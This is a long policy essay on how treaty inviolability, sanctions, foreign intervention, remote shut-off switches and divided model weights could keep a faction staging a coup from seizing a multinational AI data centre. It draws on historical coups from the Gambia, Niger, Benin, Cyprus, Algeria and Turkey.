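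Even exclusive access to AI would not supply the regime with physical goods. An AI system might design a lithography machine quickly, but the regime would still have to make more than 100,000 parts, some to tolerances that few factories in the world can reach. It would then have to learn by trial and error how to print working chips. Data centres also need transformers to connect them to the grid. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and buyers often wait two years or more for delivery.

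China's experience gives some idea of how long such dependence can last. China has been unable to buy ASML's most advanced machines since 2019. It has a far larger industrial base than almost any possible host, but in December 2025 Reuters reported that its engineers had only built a prototype of such a machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. Better AI could shorten that work considerably. Exclusion from the best machines slowed Chinese companies, but they went on training strong models with older equipment, stockpiles and imported chips.

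A leader who expected an embargo could likewise stockpile spare processors, memory and transformers. A two-year supply would cover the period in which sanctions were meant to hurt, and the leader could buy it legally before the coup. The cluster's owners would have reason to watch for such orders, particularly if the host was buying parts for machines it did not own.

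## Allies, guarantees and the use of force

Allies can suspend the host from their organizations, withdraw military support or send troops. The first two measures penalize a regime that has already taken power, while troops can stop a faction from taking it. Troops are also harder for a small state to prepare for, since its leader can stockpile processors against an embargo but has no comparable defence against a neighbour's army.

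In terms of the earlier model, intervention lowers the faction's chance of success instead of adding to C. Suppose that entering the cluster has a probability i of provoking an intervention that the coup alone would not have provoked, and that any intervention defeats the faction. The faction's chance of success with the cluster then falls from p₁ to p₁(1 − i). If the cluster would have raised that chance from 0.5 to 0.8, seizing it no longer benefits the faction once i exceeds 37.5%. To deter the same faction, sanctions had to impose a loss equal to five-sixths of the value of ruling the country. For a cluster that adds only five percentage points, an i of about 9% is enough.

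As with sanctions, the threat of force deters entry only if it is a response to the breach itself. If neighbours would send troops over the coup anyway, staying out would not prevent the intervention, and the faction may even want the computers for the fight.

### Withdrawing support

Military alliances have few formal penalties for a member whose government falls to a coup. The North Atlantic Treaty has no article on suspension, and Greece stayed in NATO under the colonels who ruled it from 1967 to 1974. Allies can still withhold weapons, training and intelligence, which matters to a regime that is fighting an insurgency or fears its neighbours.

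Allies cannot restrain a regime by threatening to leave if it wants them gone. The United States had about 1,100 soldiers in Niger in 2023 and suspended most military cooperation after the coup. The junta ended the military agreement in March 2024, and the American soldiers had left by September.

### Foreign staff as a tripwire and as hostages

A tripwire puts outside states' own people in the way of an attack, which commits those states to respond. The best-known example is the small American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. It could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that its soldiers' deaths could make it impossible for the United States to stop there. Foreign engineers and guards might give a cluster similar protection.

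The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that small forces of this kind seldom deter, because an attacker can win quickly and killing a few soldiers does not always bring in a larger army. A faction seizing a data centre might not need to kill anyone. It could expel the engineers and keep the building. The owners would therefore do better to promise a response to any entry without consent, whether or not anyone is hurt. A breach of inviolability could trigger that response, just as it could trigger an embargo.

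The same staff can become hostages. In May 1995, after NATO aircraft bombed an ammunition depot near Pale, Bosnian Serb forces seized nearly 400 United Nations peacekeepers and chained some to likely targets. NATO stopped bombing, then began a much larger campaign on 30 August, after the United Nations had moved its most exposed soldiers out of reach.

If protected staff were on site, a violent entry would fall under the 1973 convention on crimes against protected persons, but the faction could also take the staff hostage. The staff's governments might then hesitate to use force, or even to switch the machines off. Keeping few people there and rotating them often would reduce this danger but not remove it.

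### Rules that promise a reaction to coups

Article 30 of the African Union's founding treaty bars governments that come to power unconstitutionally from taking part in its activities. The Union suspended Gabon one day after the coup of August 2023, but took almost four weeks to announce Niger's suspension. It suspended Egypt in July 2013 and readmitted it the following June, after Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the general who had led the coup, won a presidential election. The Union tends not to apply the rule to self-coups. It did not suspend Tunisia when the president, Kais Saied, froze parliament in July 2021 and then ruled by decree.

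Another African treaty, the Malabo Protocol of 2014, would make it an international crime to change a government unconstitutionally, including when a leader refuses to give up power after losing an election. It has not entered into force, and it gives sitting heads of state immunity, as Niyo (2025) points out in *More Stick and Less Carrot*.

Wobig (2013), in *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*, tested whether promises of this kind prevent coups. He studied democracy clauses, which he defined as treaty provisions that penalize an interruption of democracy, with suspension among the penalties. Eight regional organizations had adopted one. Between 1991 and 2008, states bound by a clause were less likely to face a coup attempt and less likely to fall if one occurred, though the evidence varied widely between cases. Wobig argued again in a 2015 article that states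 with these clauses face fewer attempts. Statistical work on 40 regional organizations also found fewer coups where such clauses existed.

Organizations enforced the clauses consistently. According to *Coup D' tat Prevention* (2017), an online reprint of the dissertation's introduction, after every successful coup in a bound state since 2000, they either suspended the state or condemned the coup and withheld suspension only after the new rulers promised early elections. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, the Organization of American States suspended the country, and sanctions may have cost it as much as $2 billion, but Micheletti's government held out until the election it had planned.

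Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because stable states may be more likely to sign. Suppose a region has 50 stable countries, each with a 1% yearly risk of a coup attempt, and 50 fragile ones, each with a 5% risk. If 40 of the stable countries and 10 of the fragile ones sign, the average risk is 1.8% among members and 4.2% among non-members. The clause would appear to cut the risk by more than half even if it had no effect.

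Selection could also hide a real effect, because leaders of new democracies have the most to fear from their own officers and so have a strong reason to seek outside guarantors. Timing complicates the comparison too, since the clauses spread while Western governments were putting more pressure on coup leaders. Marinov and Goemans (2014) argue in *Coups and Democracy* that this pressure helps to explain why coups became rarer after 1991. Wobig's study period ends before the run of coups that began in Mali in 2020. Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger were all subject to regional anti-coup rules when soldiers took power there.

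Even a fully effective democracy clause would protect a cluster only indirectly. It might prevent a coup, but after one the host would be suspended whether or not soldiers entered the site. Presidents have a personal interest in punishing coups in neighbouring countries, because an unpunished coup could encourage their own officers to attempt one. Few would feel the same urgency about the seizure of a foreign-owned data centre.

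### The Gambia, Niger and Benin

ECOWAS has gone further than suspension by sending troops. Yahya Jammeh, who had taken power in the Gambia in a coup in 1994, lost the election of December 2016, conceded, and then rejected the result on 9 December. The winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office on 19 January 2017 in the Gambian embassy in Dakar, Senegal, and asked for help. Within hours 7,000 ECOWAS troops, most of them Senegalese, entered the Gambia, according to Niyo. They paused to allow a last round of talks, and Jammeh flew into exile two days later. His army chief had already said his soldiers would not fight.

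In Niger the threat came much faster but was not carried out. On 30 July 2023, four days after the coup, ECOWAS gave the junta one week to restore President Bazoum and said that it might use force. The deadline passed on 6 August, and on 10 August ECOWAS leaders ordered a standby force to prepare, but no troops crossed the border. Mali and Burkina Faso had declared that they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves, and Nigeria's Senate had urged its president to find a political solution. The junta also held Bazoum and, the Associated Press reported, had told an American envoy that it would kill Bazoum if neighbouring countries intervened.

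The coup attempt in Benin began at about 2:10 a.m. on 7 December 2025, when mutinous soldiers attacked the home of President Patrice Talon's chief military aide. Loyal guards later drove the mutineers back from the presidential palace after 30 to 45 minutes of fighting. Eight soldiers then announced on state television that they had removed Talon. At 11:09 a.m., the interior minister said the army had defeated the attempt, but fighting continued.

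AFP's *Nigerian presidency confirms military intervention in Benin* (2025) reports that Benin's foreign ministry had sent Nigeria two requests, one for immediate air support and one for ground troops that would carry out only missions approved by the Beninese command. Nigerian aircraft attacked the camp where the mutineers had regrouped. France supplied intelligence and logistics to Benin and shared intelligence with Nigeria, according to Reuters' *France provided logistical support to Benin to thwart coup, Elysee says* (2025). ECOWAS announced at 7:37 p.m. that it was sending soldiers from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana.

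| | The Gambia, 2016–17 | Niger, 2023 | Benin, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for help | Elected successor, from Senegal | Deposed president, in captivity | Sitting president's government |
| Who controlled the army | Jammeh, though it would not fight for him | The junta | Mostly the government |
| Outside forces | 7,000 ECOWAS troops | None | Nigerian jets and troops, French support, then an ECOWAS force |
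| Time until they acted | 41 days after Jammeh rejected the result | Never | Less than a day |
| Outcome | Jammeh left | The junta stayed | The government survived |

Outsiders may have contributed less in Benin than the speed of their response suggests. The commander of the republican guard said that French special forces had flown in for "mopping up operations" after the Beninese army had done the job (eNCA's *French special forces helped Benin after attempted coup*). He had reason to praise his own men, but they did defend the palace alone. Romuald Wadagni has since been elected to succeed Talon, and AFP's *Benin president reshuffles army top brass a year after foiled coup* (2026) reports that he changed the military leadership in November 2026.

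Nigeria also had its own reasons to act. In *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, an International Crisis Group analysis, Obasi mentions security cooperation against jihadists, a trade agreement signed that June, and President Bola Tinubu's wish to recover the prestige he had lost over Niger. Having troops nearby was not enough by itself in Guinea-Bissau, where a small ECOWAS force already in the country did not stop officers from seizing power on 26 November 2025, eleven days before the attempt in Benin.

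Foreign troops would be more likely to recapture a cluster than to prevent its seizure. Even the forces that came to Benin's aid would have arrived too late to prevent it. The mutineers in Cotonou held the television station for hours, and in South Korea soldiers reached the election commission's computer room within four minutes.

### Who may ask for help

The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. The recognized exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action authorized by the Security Council. Many scholars hold that the ban does not cover force used with the host government's valid consent, so the legality of a rescue may depend on who can give that consent.

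There was little doubt that Talon's government in Benin could invite foreign troops, because it was recognized and still commanded most of the army. Niger was a harder case because the traditional test allows only a government in effective control to invite them, and Bazoum controlled nothing. Svenja Raube counters in Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS Threat to Use Force in Niger* that scholars presume a recognized government to remain in control even when its control has become fictitious. Barrow also had little control when he invited ECOWAS into the Gambia. African states have increasingly accepted an elected leader's request, but Niyo considers the point unsettled.

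A self-coup makes it harder to establish who can invite foreign help, because the person who would normally do so is the one breaking the constitution. The Gambia had an election winner who could take the oath abroad, but a president who closes parliament mid-term leaves no such successor. Foreign governments would then have to decide whether the speaker of parliament or a court could speak for the state.

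A treaty could try to settle this by recording the host's consent in advance. Niger had ratified the ECOWAS protocol of 1999, which allows military intervention after an unconstitutional change of government. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent needs fresh confirmation to be valid and whether a junta can revoke it. Niyo suggests restricting revocation for a time, because otherwise a clause meant to prevent illegal seizures of power would lapse as soon as one succeeded.

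### Cyprus, 1974

Cyprus is a case in which a guarantor acted. Under the Treaty of Guarantee, signed at its independence from Britain in August 1960, Cyprus promised to maintain its independence and constitution, and Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed them. If anyone broke the treaty, Article IV required the guarantors to consult. If they could not agree on joint action, each could act alone, but only with "the sole aim" of restoring the arrangements the treaty set up (Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Treaty of Guarantee*, 2024). The article does not mention force.

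On 15 July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, led by Greek officers and backed by the junta in Athens, overthrew President Makarios. It installed Nikos Sampson, a supporter of union with Greece, which the treaty forbade. Turkey's prime minister flew to London two days later to propose joint action, but Britain declined. Turkish troops landed on 20 July. By 24 July both Sampson and the Greek junta had lost power.

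A guarantor with no other aim could have begun to withdraw at that point. Instead, Turkey launched a second offensive on 14 August, after peace talks failed, which left it in control of about 36% of the island. Some 200,000 Greek Cypriots lost their homes, and tens of thousands of Turkish Cypriots later moved north. The island remains divided, and only Turkey recognizes the state that Turkish Cypriots declared in the north in 1983.

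Turkey's defenders argue that Turkish Cypriots had suffered years of violence and exclusion, and that restoring the 1960 constitution would not have made them safe. Even so, Article IV's statement of purpose did not limit what Turkey did once its army had landed. The article specified no place or date for withdrawal, and it left each guarantor to judge its own conduct.

The same treaty protected two specific sites, the areas around Britain's military bases at Akrotiri and Dhekelia. Neither the coup's leaders nor the Turkish army tried to capture them, and Britain still holds both. But Britain had sovereignty over the bases and thousands of soldiers there, which few hosts would grant the owners of a data centre.

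### A clause that lets members defend the site

A cluster treaty could be much narrower than Article IV. It might permit force only inside the perimeter, only to evacuate staff or disable the machines, and only for a few days. It might also require several members to agree, which would stop a single neighbour from using the cluster as a pretext. Reaching that agreement would take time, and a member friendly to the faction could delay it further.

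Even a clause this narrow would depend on the host's consent. If a court held that a regime in effective control could withdraw that consent, the clause could not authorize an operation the regime opposed, because the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties and states cannot contract out of the ban on force. A regional body would then need the Security Council's approval for enforcement action. The states that owned a data centre could claim self-defence, but they would have a weak case that soldiers who entered it without firing a shot had committed an armed attack on them.

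Guards already stationed inside with the host's agreement would raise fewer legal difficulties, since no troops would need to cross a border during the crisis. They might delay a platoon but could not defeat an army. They might also join the fighting, as happened in Cyprus, where a parallel treaty allowed 950 Greek and 650 Turkish soldiers to be based on the island and both contingents fought in 1974.

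### When the host is the strongest member

ECOWAS could threaten Jammeh because Senegal and Nigeria were far stronger than the Gambia. MacAskill's plan would put half of the computing power in the United States, and no coalition of the other founders could land troops there to recover a data centre. An American regime could also veto any Security Council resolution against it.

Allies could still refuse American requests. France and Spain closed their airspace to American bombers for the 1986 raid on Libya, and Turkey's parliament refused in 2003 to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. If European and Asian allies closed their bases to American forces, those forces would lose much of their reach, and senior officers would understand that better than most politicians. The allies would also lose American protection, so Japan or South Korea might hesitate. A faction concerned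 mainly with controlling Washington could also accept losing influence overseas for some months.

Some proposals therefore rely on the threat to destroy the machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rival states sabotage any project that seems about to give one country dominance through AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other. The measures range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. To keep a crisis limited, states would announce the measures in advance, build data centres far from cities and perhaps share control of off-switches.

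MAIM is meant to deter a country from trying to dominate others. A faction that used a cluster only against its own citizens might not provoke a rival. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal, covers that case more directly. It would concentrate most advanced computing in a few sites under an international organization and let a minority of members, perhaps 30%, switch a site off. In extreme cases, including when a host kept the hardware for itself or someone had captured the organization, any state with the means could bomb the site.

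Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that the threat of sabotage would produce the stability its proponents expect. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines the conditions such a threat must meet to deter, including that outsiders can monitor progress and that an attack would stop it. A protected cluster is easier to monitor than a secret research project, because troops entering a building are easier to detect than an advance in software.

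Credibility is a bigger problem when the host has nuclear weapons. Suppose an ally puts the harm from a faction keeping the cluster at 100 and the chance that a strike would disable it at 80%. The strike then prevents an expected harm of 80. If the harm from war with the host would be 2,000, a 4% risk of war cancels that benefit. The faction can make the same estimate and conclude that Britain or the Netherlands will not bomb Virginia. A nuclear rival such as China might threaten the faction more convincingly, but a Chinese strike on American soil would carry a far greater risk of war and could rally the country behind the faction.

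Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone had planned for it, and that the right measures can make this less dangerous. That is a reasonable argument for preparing hotlines and agreed limits between rivals, but it offers little help to the smaller owners of an American cluster, who would still need the will and the means to strike.

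Building clusters in remote places would also have drawbacks during a coup. It would keep missile strikes away from cities, but foreign engineers living on the site would be the most likely casualties, and a faction could keep them there to deter a strike. A remote site would also be easier to seize in the first place. Citizens in Seoul reached the National Assembly within minutes and stood in the soldiers' way, but few people would live close enough to a desert data centre to do the same.

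## What changes when the protected site is an AI cluster

A fugitive in an embassy rarely determines whether a coup succeeds. Haya de la Torre spent five years inside the Colombian embassy in Lima, and General Odría governed Peru the whole time. An AI cluster could matter far more, because whoever controls it can get a large amount of work done without persuading people to do it. But a faction that already has plenty of computing power would gain much less from one more site.

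### The value of the chips and the models

In July 2026, more than 60 giant AI data centres were operating or under construction worldwide. Their combined capacity equalled that of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*), an average of 200,000 per site. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is also a common middle estimate for the human brain. If each copy of a model needs no more computation than a brain, as Forethought assumed, an average site could run about 200,000 copies continuously.

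The models on the site may be worth more to a faction than the chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. A faction that seized today's best publicly available closed models would therefore be only months ahead of opponents who had their own chips and a downloaded model.

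A multinational project might have a much longer lead. Under the plan Forethought published in January 2026, members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If that worked, the project would have models that nobody could download or buy elsewhere. Its monopoly is meant to make AI development safer, but it would also make the clusters more tempting to seize.

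### Hosts with computing power to spare

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, while China's was about 10%. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

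An American faction could commandeer one of those companies without touching a treaty site. If the United States holds 72% of the world's stock, an average giant data centre is only about 0.6% of the American total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the leading AI laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, which leaves much of the remaining American stock available for other work. In the earlier decision model, spare chips raise p₀, the faction's chance of winning without the cluster, and reduce what the cluster adds.

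In a host country smaller than Germany, Japan or France, by contrast, one site of 200,000 chips might contain most of the national computing power. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that even those three had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters. A faction in the smaller country would gain more from seizing the site, but other countries could also pressure the faction more easily.

The owners of an American site should therefore worry mainly about protecting the models, because a faction in Washington could find chips elsewhere, whereas owners of a site in a small country have to protect both the models and the chips.

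### Three clocks

The value of a cluster during a coup also depends on timing. One clock measures how long the faction needs to take the site. Another runs from entry until the machines are doing the faction's work, and a third from entry until outsiders stop them. If all goes well for the faction, its hours of use are

hours of use = time outsiders need to react − time needed to put the machines to work.

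If the result is zero or less, the faction has a building full of equipment that never helped it.

Taking the site is usually quick. Soldiers in Seoul reached the election commission's computer room four minutes after Yoon's declaration, and most data centres have guards who could stop burglars but not a battalion. Starting to use the machines could take minutes if the operators cooperate and weeks if they refuse. Outsiders may take less than a day to respond, as in Benin, or several years if they rely on arbitration. In two earlier coups, nuclear weapons or devices were on disputed ground, and the time needed to use them mattered more than the guards.

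### Reggane, April 1961

France was preparing its fourth nuclear test at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, when four generals opposed to Algerian independence seized Algiers on the night of 21 April 1961. Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, uses memoirs, interviews and official records to reconstruct what followed. News of the coup reached the base at about 9 a.m. on 22 April. The French government ordered the base to explode the device early, although the engineers had asked for a delay until 1 May to finish their preparations.

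General Maurice Challe, the leader of the coup, telephoned the test commander, General Jean Thiry, and asked him to hold off. The physicist Yves Rocard recalled Challe's request as "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry wavered for about a day. The general commanding French forces in the Sahara had sided with the rebels and was pressing him to wait, while the scientists on the base urged him to go ahead. Thiry exploded the device at 6:05 a.m. on Tuesday, 69 hours after the news had arrived. The generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier, but those on the base did not know that.

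Those events are fairly well documented, but the motives are disputed. According to a 1968 account, France exploded the device to keep it from the rebels. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins dismissed that story in 2008, but he allows in his later book that the rebels "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device", in the words of RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013). Three men who had worked with President de Gaulle said he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. People at the base remembered a concern that Algiers might use the device as a bargaining chip.

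Tertrais thinks both accounts are partly right. In his view, de Gaulle wanted a display of authority, while Thiry chose the day partly out of fear of capture and partly because of the weather. He argues that a government expecting an imminent raid would have destroyed the device at once, but the base waited for the usual dawn firing time and went ahead with a planned military exercise. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* (2022), an essay on how the French have retold the episode, repeats his finding that there is no evidence of a serious plan to seize the bomb.

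The rebels would have struggled to use the device anyway, because it was built for testing and the machinery that assembled it was in a tower some 50 kilometres from the stores. They could have boasted of having it or bargained with it, but they could not have dropped it as a bomb. The guard force was small, apparently one company of soldiers and a platoon of gendarmes, and some of the troops sent for the exercise openly sympathized with the coup. But to capture the base from outside, the generals would have had to fly perhaps a regiment about 1,000 miles south when they needed every regiment on the coast. Tertrais concludes that their best option was to win the coup first and take over the base afterwards.

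A faction that expected to win quickly without a cluster might treat it the same way. But Thiry's hesitation is the more useful warning for a cluster's owners. He alone had the power to deny the rebels the device, and he had contradictory orders from two men he might soon have to obey and no standing rule about whose orders to follow.

France's decision to explode its device was also easier than a cluster owner's decision to disable the cluster would be. France had always meant to explode the device and lost only a good test, with a yield of about one kiloton instead of the expected 6 to 18. Owners who disable a cluster may lose equipment worth billions, or at least weeks of work, and they would lose as much in a false alarm as in a real one.

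### Incirlik, July 2016

Incirlik is a Turkish air base that American forces use by agreement with Turkey. When part of the Turkish military attempted a coup on 15 July 2016, the base reportedly held about 50 American B61 nuclear bombs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*. American forces were responsible for guarding the bombs, which were in underground vaults inside a fenced zone. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America’s nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016) estimated the dedicated guard at about 130 people.

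The plotters used the Turkish part of Incirlik air base. A tanker aircraft took off from there to refuel the F-16s that bombed parliament, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016). As the coup failed, the Turkish base commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, asked the Americans for asylum. They refused, reportedly telling him that the base was Turkish soil, and Turkish police later arrested him. The police came onto the base several times over the following days, but an American sergeant said they never questioned American personnel or searched American facilities.

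The lawful government put far more pressure on the Americans than the plotters did. Local authorities barred movement on and off the base, according to DW's *Turkey's Incirlik air base 'sealed off'* (2016). Turkey also closed its airspace to military aircraft, which stopped American missions against Islamic State. The Pentagon announced on 17 July that the airspace had reopened (Cook, 2016, *Pentagon press secretary comments on situations in Turkey*). The base ran on generators for six days. Commercial electricity returned on 22 July, according to U.S. European Command's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base*.

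Turkey's reasons are less certain. A presidential spokesman called the restrictions a temporary safety measure and said Turkey had to be sure that nobody would use the base for further attacks, according to Reuters' *U.S. Resumes Anti-ISIS Airstrikes From Turkish Base* (2016). That is a plausible reason for closing the airspace, since the plotters had just flown from the base, but it does not explain why the power stayed off for five days after flights resumed. President Erdoğan was also demanding that the United States extradite Fethullah Gülen, the cleric he blamed for the coup, so the power cut may have been a form of pressure. Officials may also have left the power off because they had more urgent problems.

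The bombs had protections that did not depend on Turkey respecting a boundary. They were heavy and hard to move without special equipment, and they reportedly needed a code to arm them. According to the Congressional Research Service, these features are meant to delay an intruder while security forces regain control, and Turkey had no aircraft equipped to carry the bombs. The plotters therefore had little to gain from attacking the vaults, so the fact that they did not is weak evidence that the guards or the agreement deterred anyone.

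In the late 1960s, congressional staff told the State Department that Turkish coup leaders might seize poorly protected American nuclear weapons, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive. The staff had also heard that NATO's commander twice came close to ordering the weapons out of Turkey during the 1960 coup, though he later denied it. Aircraft can remove bombs from an unstable country in a night, but the owners of a data centre could not move 200,000 chips that quickly.

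The cluster's owners can copy much of the Incirlik arrangement. They can make the machines useless without authorization from abroad and install generators with fuel for a week. But the generators would also keep the site running for whoever holds it, so the owners would need a way to stop the computing that doesn't depend on a power cut.

### Restraints that act in time

Most of the restraints that protect an embassy work too slowly to protect a cluster that a faction needs within days. Lost recognition, frozen assets and an end to chip deliveries mainly restrain a regime that has already won and has time to decide what to do with the cluster. Disobedience can still be fast enough if the engineers stop work when troops enter, because the faction then has to find others who understand that particular system. In a host as strong as the United States, allies could not carry out a rescue like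 the one in Benin, and their only response likely to take effect within hours is a remote shut-off.

### An illustrative timeline

Inviolability under a treaty could delay a faction's seizure of a cluster and speed up the owners' decision to shut it down. Suppose the cluster has a reliable shut-off, troops reach its gate one hour after a coup begins, and the faction's engineers need 12 hours from entry to run their own work on the machines. Without a treaty, the officer at the gate shows an emergency decree and the site manager lets the troops in. The owners' governments then spend a day establishing who gave the order and whether the law allows them to disable machines in another country. With a treaty, the manager insists on a code from a named official abroad, and the officer spends two hours checking with his superiors before he forces the gate. The treaty names entry without consent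 as the signal to shut down, so the owners need only two hours to confirm the entry from the cameras.

| Event | Hours after the coup begins, without treaty status | With treaty status |
|---|---|---|
| Troops reach the gate | 1 | 1 |
| Troops enter | 1 | 3 |
| The faction could start its own work | 13 | 15 |
| Owners disable the machines | 30 | 5 |
| Hours of use for the faction | 17 | 0 |

All these times are invented, but changing them shows which delay matters. If the soldiers in the treaty case break in at once, as they did in Seoul, the owners disable the machines at hour 3 and the faction still gets no use of them, so nearly all of the treaty's benefit comes from the agreed signal. If the operators cooperate and the faction needs only one hour to start using the machines, it gets 28 hours of use without the treaty and one hour with it. If the site has no shut-off, the treaty only delays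 the faction's first useful hour from hour 13 to hour 15.

### Remote shut-off

A remote shut-off stops the faction from using the chips, at least for a time. The January plan leaves open whether the leader of one founding country could use the shut-off alone.

Requiring more founders to agree before the site can be shut down makes the switch harder to misuse but more likely to fail when needed. Suppose each of the eight founders other than the host has an 80% chance of responding in time during a real seizure, and a 1% chance each year of wanting to shut the site down for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. If any one of them can act, the switch almost certainly works when needed, but there is nearly an 8% chance of misuse every year. If six must agree, misuse becomes very unlikely, but the switch fails in one seizure out of five. If three must agree, the switch works 99.9% of the time,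 and the yearly risk of misuse is below one in 10,000.

The calculation assumes the eight governments are independent, which makes the rule of three look better than it is. Allies share intelligence, so three of them could easily believe the same false report. They might also all hesitate if the faction was holding their engineers.

Hardware that could shut off a seized cluster is not ready either. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips, and found that those most useful for treaties, including enforcement built into the hardware, were the least mature. He cites estimates that one mechanism, on-chip metering of computation, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If similar enforcement hardware took as long and work had begun when he wrote in April 2026, it would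 be common some time between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also argues that such hardware should aim to make tampering evident, because making it impossible is unrealistic. A state that holds a site for months has the time and laboratories to work around a shut-off, so a shut-off is more likely to delay its use of the chips for a long time than to prevent it permanently.

The host has to trust that the switch will not be used against it. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a security processor that would sit beside each AI chip, prove what the chip had done and limit what it could do next. The paper warns that a bloc that designed this processor alone could plant flaws in it and later restrict another bloc's chips. Its proposed remedies include a jointly designed processor, or two processors from rival blocs whose outputs must match.

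### Divided weights and several hosts

Dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders keeps the model from the faction, but it doesn't protect the chips. If six of nine founders must agree to unlock the weights, a host government with one share needs five more. But any four founders can block the other five, so a small group could hold up the whole project in an ordinary quarrel. And if four founders lost their shares, nobody could restore the model.

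Division protects a stored model better than one in use, because the machines that run a model must be able to compute with all of it. A cluster that was serving the members when troops arrived would therefore be more exposed than one that held only locked copies. The loss of weights can also outlast the loss of hardware, because owners who recover a building recover its chips but can never be sure that nobody kept a copy of the weights. A faction that failed to get the weights could still run a downloaded model on any working chips.

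Spreading the sites across several countries prevents the faction from having a monopoly on the models, since the other founders could keep running them and use them to help its opponents. This protection is the hardest to delay because it requires no vote during the crisis.

But more hosts mean more governments that might fall. Suppose each host has a 1% chance each year of an unlawful seizure in which a faction takes its site. With one host, the chance of losing everything is 1%. With nine equal sites in nine countries, the chance that a faction takes at least one is about 8.6%. The average loss of chips is still 1% of the total a year, and no single faction gets more than a ninth. But if every site keeps a usable copy of the weights, the chance that some faction obtains the model rises almost ninefold. Spreading the sites therefore makes it more important to protect the weights. The January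 plan would also put half of the computing power in one country, which is far from an equal split.

### What the treaty adds to the switch

If Japan disabled computers in Virginia during an American crisis and no agreement allowed it, the United States could call it an attack on its sovereignty. Lawyers disagree about how far the rule protecting sovereignty applies to remote operations, but few governments would want to settle that question during a coup. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot complain of an act to which it validly consented. A host gives that consent in advance if it agrees in the treaty to a shut-off after any unauthorized entry. A regime may try to withdraw the consent, but letting owners switch off their own machines raises none of the difficulties of consenting to foreign troops.

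The engineers who operate the switch also need legal protection, because they might otherwise be prosecuted for sabotage or sued for damages by customers if they disable a large data centre. The treaty can give them immunity and tell them when to act. A duty officer at a cluster would only have to know whether someone had entered without consent, whereas Thiry had to guess which general would win before he could tell which order was lawful.

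A clear signal also limits when the owners may shut the cluster off. A disputed election or a state of emergency would not justify a shut-off if nobody had approached the site, so a rival government could not use the switch to influence the host's politics.

A self-coup may not trigger the signal, because its leader may already have lawful access to the models: the host is a member and its agencies are customers. Forethought would require a two-thirds majority for decisions on deployment and on releasing weights. This would stop a new American government from changing those rules by itself, but not from misusing access it already had. The treaty would need a separate rule for suspending a host's access, and the members would have to judge whether the constitution had been broken, which is slower and more disputable than checking whether anyone had forced their way into the site.

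### If technical denial works, why have a treaty?

A sceptic can accept all this and still call the treaty superfluous. If the machines stop when troops enter, the faction gains nothing by entering, whether or not a treaty forbids it. The chiefs of the three Soviet strategic services needed no treaty when they cut the leaders of the August 1991 Moscow coup off from the nuclear command system, an episode described in the introduction to the volume with Tertrais's chapter.

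The objection is right about a perfect switch, but the earlier decision model shows that a treaty can still deter a seizure when the switch is imperfect. Suppose a cluster would raise the faction's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, and the breach cost is still 30, with a 50% chance that outsiders impose it without a treaty and a 90% chance with one. If the faction thinks the shut-off is 80% likely to work, the cluster is worth 12 to it on average. The expected breach cost is 8.4 without the treaty and 15.1 with it, so the faction stays out only if there is a treaty. The treaty has this effect whenever the faction puts the switch's reliability between about 74% and 86%. Below that range the faction seizes the cluster even with a treaty, and above it the faction stays out even without one.

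That range is fairly narrow, and deterrence alone would be a modest reason for a treaty. The stronger reply is that foreign owners need the treaty to install the switch and keep it working. The Soviet commanders already had the authority to disable their own country's system, but foreign owners have to persuade a host to allow a switch on its territory and then check for years that it is still there.

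Aarne and Petrie suggest detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. To keep a tenth of a 200,000-chip site beyond the owners' control, a host would have to get 20,000 altered devices past that test, and the chance that the sample would include none of them is about one in 500 million. But the test covers the devices only when they leave the factory. After installation, the owners depend on their own staff inside the building and on a rule that keeps the host's officials out unless the owners agree. Inviolability may do more to protect the switch over twenty peaceful years than to protect the building during a coup.

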